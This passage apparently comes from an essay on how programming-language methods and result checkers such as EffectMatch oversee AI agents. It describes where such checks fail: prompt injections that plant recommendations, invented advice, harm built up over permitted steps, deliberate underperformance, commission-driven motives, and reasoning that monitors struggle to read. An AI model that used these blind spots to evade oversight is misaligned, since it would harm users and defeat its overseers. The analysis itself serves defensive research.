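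EffectMatch runs the command inside a transaction that it holds open, so the database can still undo everything. It records all the changes, including those that triggers make, and compares them with *A*. The database makes the changes permanent if *E* = *A* and discards them otherwise. If EffectMatch can't establish that it has seen every relevant change, it treats the outcome as unknown and doesn't let later steps rely on it. The application has to supply *A*, because an agent that supplied it would only be checking its work against its own approval.

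One test shows why judging operations before they run, however carefully, can't replace checking their results. The researchers prepared 38 pairs of operations. One operation in each pair was clean and the other caused a hidden extra change, but the information available before the run was identical. Given only that information, GPT-5.6 Sol approved eight pairs and withheld the other 30, so it allowed eight clean operations and prevented 30 hidden changes. A better judge couldn't have made more than 38 correct decisions, because approving the clean operation in a pair means approving the other one too. A checker that looked at the results could allow all 38 clean operations and stop all 38 hidden changes.

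The largest comparison used 206 tasks from shopping, customer support and travel, with three runs of each under every condition:

| Out of 618 runs | No check | Undo if a tool reports an error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal runs that saved the correct result | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| Runs with a missing write that saved a wrong result | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Runs with a duplicated write that saved a wrong result | 138 | 138 | 0 |

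Some faults were harmless. For instance, setting an order's status to "cancelled" twice leaves the order as it should be. EffectMatch let such faults through, whereas undoing the work after any tool error threw away 21 correct results from normal runs.

These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the researchers planted the faults and defined a correct result using a saved clean run of each task, which a company facing a new task wouldn't have. Twelve of the business tasks provide more relevant evidence, because Zhang and colleagues worked out the approved result for each from the request, the starting data and the business rules. On these, EffectMatch saved all 36 normal results and rejected all 117 wrong ones. It did equally well on three database tasks, but fifteen tasks is a small sample, and writing down every permitted change takes considerable work.

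The designer also still has to choose what counts as one event. EffectMatch can record every write or only the net change. If an agent changes a price and then changes it back, recording every write gives two events, while recording the net change gives none. The designer also decides which data to observe, though EffectMatch won't run a database operation if it finds a route to lasting changes that it neither observes nor blocks.

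Some outcomes can't be held back until they have been inspected. When a change happens on another company's computers, EffectMatch may only be able to detect a mismatch afterwards and stop the steps that depend on the change. For example, nobody can take back a tip sent through the Philadelphia police form once it has arrived.

### Advice is one permitted message

Suppose the travel assistant invents a bedbug problem at the hotel near the conference and tells the employee about it. The message contains no secret, goes to the right person and uses no special permission. The harness records only that the assistant sent some text. The harm comes from the employee's own decision to book somewhere else, which happens after the last event that the checker monitors.

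A prompt injection can do real harm without moving private data to an unauthorised destination or triggering a capability outside the agent's permissions. Odersky and colleagues argue that it must do one or the other, but in their own tests, one attack did neither and still got a planted hotel recommendation into the agent's answer. EffectMatch would also miss this kind of harm, since it compares business records and doesn't count the conversation as a result.

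The best solution from programming language research is to have the model write less of the message. The harness could copy prices, times and ratings directly from the booking system, so the model can't misstate them. It could also use origin labels to mark sentences that depend on an outsider's text, which would have warned the user about the planted recommendation.

This restriction reduces the room for manipulation but doesn't remove it. An assistant that may only put eight accurate hotel listings in order still has 40,320 possible orders, and people probably look hardest at the top of a list. More is also lost to the restriction as the advice becomes more valuable. It suits fares and opening hours, but someone who wants to know whether to accept a job abroad needs an answer that nobody could have prepared as a template. A type for `Text` contributes almost nothing in that kind of conversation,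 so the model's honesty matters a great deal.

### Harm that builds up over permitted steps

Over several weeks, the assistant answers questions from the conference organisers. It tells them when the employee arrives, that her partner is coming too, and which town they are flying from. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but a stranger could work out from them together when the house will be empty.

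A checker that judges each action by itself will miss this, but a checker can also keep a record of earlier actions. The label on a document already records everything that went into it, and Ciliberto and colleagues keep a running total of money committed. In another of their examples, an agent manages a small investment portfolio, and the record counts every pending order at the most it could cost, so the total stays within the limit even if all the orders go through at the worst price.

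Some languages can do something similar for privacy. Jason Reed and Benjamin Pierce designed one in 2010 whose types track how much any one person's data can affect a result. It uses differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to answers about a group. Each answer has a privacy cost *ε*, and the costs add up:

total cost ≤ *ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + … + *ε*ₙ

If a program has a budget of 1 and each answer uses 0.1, it may answer ten questions. This works for statistics about many people, but not for telling a hotel when a particular guest arrives.

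Memory solves the problem when somebody can name the quantity that is building up and the checker sees all of it, but neither is guaranteed. If employees gradually stop checking the assistant's choices because it is usually right, no counter in the harness goes up. The harm can also be spread over many agents. Suppose 500 assistants each reserve three refundable seats on a popular flight, intending to keep one. Every reservation is within the rules, but together they hold 1,500 seats for 500 travellers. The airline could set a limit because it sees all the reservations, but a harness that watches one assistant sees only that assistant's three.

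### What the agent leaves undone

The checker has nothing to inspect when the assistant omits an action. For example, the assistant may not mention that the employee's passport expires during the trip, or it may look at only one airline's website and report that it found the cheapest flight.

Languages can catch the simpler omissions. If a program has to return a `Receipt`, it can't finish normally without one. A postcondition can require an email to the manager, and if the email only has to be sent "eventually", adding a deadline lets a monitor detect when it is late. Checking results is especially useful for catching omissions. On the twelve business tasks, the system that undid its work after a tool error accepted all 36 runs with a missing write, because omitting a call produces no error. EffectMatch rejected all 36.

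Poor effort is hard to detect by checking individual actions. A checker can compare prices to confirm that a flight to Lisbon is the cheapest of the 40 that a search returned, but it can't confirm that the search was a good one. The developer could require the agent to search at least five airlines, but the agent could satisfy that with five airlines that don't fly to Lisbon. Effort is usually checkable when a good answer is easy to recognise once found, as with a mathematical proof or a cheaper fare from the same list. A good market analysis or literature review isn't easy to recognise in this way.

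Deliberate poor effort is even harder to detect, because an agent that fails on purpose can leave the same trace as one that lacks the ability. Telling them apart requires knowing what else the agent could have done, which again depends on a set of runs rather than a single one.

### When the world does not wait for the next action

Driving is continuous, unlike a tool call, which has a beginning and an end. Ciliberto and colleagues use a car to explain why lists of permitted actions are so hard to write. Saying that a crash is unsafe is much easier than identifying every situation in which accelerating, braking or steering could lead to one.

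Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle, and a checker looks at it every tenth of a second. The car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. But a rule that permits acceleration whenever 25 metres are free would cause a crash, because the car keeps moving and may speed up before the next check. With speed *v*, maximum acceleration *a*, braking *b* and time *t* between checks, the free distance *d* has to satisfy:

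*d* ≥ *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b*

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before the next check, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. If the car can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, *d* must be at least 27.8 metres.

Programming language research also offers a way to handle the gaps between actions. André Platzer's differential dynamic logic (2008) describes systems in which a program makes separate decisions while equations govern the motion between them. With it, an engineer can prove once that a rule prevents a crash at every instant, including between checks. Treating the actions as separate is then a safe simplification, because the proof covers the time between them.

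The proof holds only if its numbers are right, and on ice *b* is far below 8. Stopping the program is also no longer a safe default. A monitor can cancel a booking by ending the run, but if it ends the program that steers a car, the car keeps moving with nothing steering it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin et al., 2013) therefore distinguishes events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A physical system needs a safe fallback action, and someone has to show that it is always available.

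### What an agent can do and what it wants

Two assistants book the same hotel, one because it is close to the conference and the other because it pays their maker a commission. If their requests are identical, any rule that checks only requests gives the same result for both. Developers can look for the difference in the reasoning a model writes before acting, but OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes from two imperfect measures that models will become harder to monitor this way as they get more intelligent.

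One could object that programming language methods address what an agent can do in place of the harder question of what it wants. Alignment is supposed to cover unforeseen cases, and an agent's aims determine what it does in them.

Ciliberto and colleagues see an advantage in not having to know a model's intentions. They argue that people have always had to cooperate without knowing each other's intentions, and that contracts and the institutions that enforce them made this possible. Training can make a model more likely to comply but can't guarantee it, whereas their guarantees hold for any agent. Odersky and colleagues likewise design for a model that may be fully cooperating with an attacker. A company can then use a model today without waiting for researchers to agree on its motives, which may take years.

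This reply is convincing when the worst thing an agent is permitted to do is tolerable. Zhou and colleagues' bibliography agent can do nothing worse to its file than fill it with irrelevant papers, so its motives hardly matter. An agent that runs a company's correspondence could ruin important relationships using only permitted emails. Ciliberto and colleagues observe that an agent becomes more useful as its authority grows, which means there will be steady pressure to move from agents like the first to agents like the second. They add that an agent optimising within a contract's clauses exploits precisely the cases where those clauses fail to give the intended protection. An agent's aims therefore matter more as it is allowed to do more, and limits on its actions become a weaker substitute for good aims.

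### Where behaviour really does come as separate actions

The assumption that behaviour consists of separate, inspectable actions is nearly true of payments. A bank transfer has an amount, a recipient, a time and an identifier. The bank can refuse it before any money moves, and the bank's rules determine what it means, so an order to transfer 900 euros is for that amount whatever the agent intended. File access is similar, since programs normally have to open files through the operating system, which can refuse.

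Long before there were AI agents, banks had to deal with customers they couldn't trust, and operating systems had to run programs written by strangers. Both therefore came to use separate requests that can be recorded and refused, and a harness can use these existing mechanisms. Databases, user accounts and door locks have much the same structure.

A rule about such systems is most reliable when it concerns past events. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a hotel booking. A record that the service confirmed the booking at noon on Monday stays true even if the booking is cancelled on Tuesday, but a record that the booking is currently confirmed can become false while the agent is doing nothing.

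Programming agents are an in-between case. The operating system can monitor each file the agent writes, and permissions can confine the agent to one folder. But that single write may create a program that takes many further actions when a customer runs it later. Nobody will check those actions unless the program also runs under a harness.
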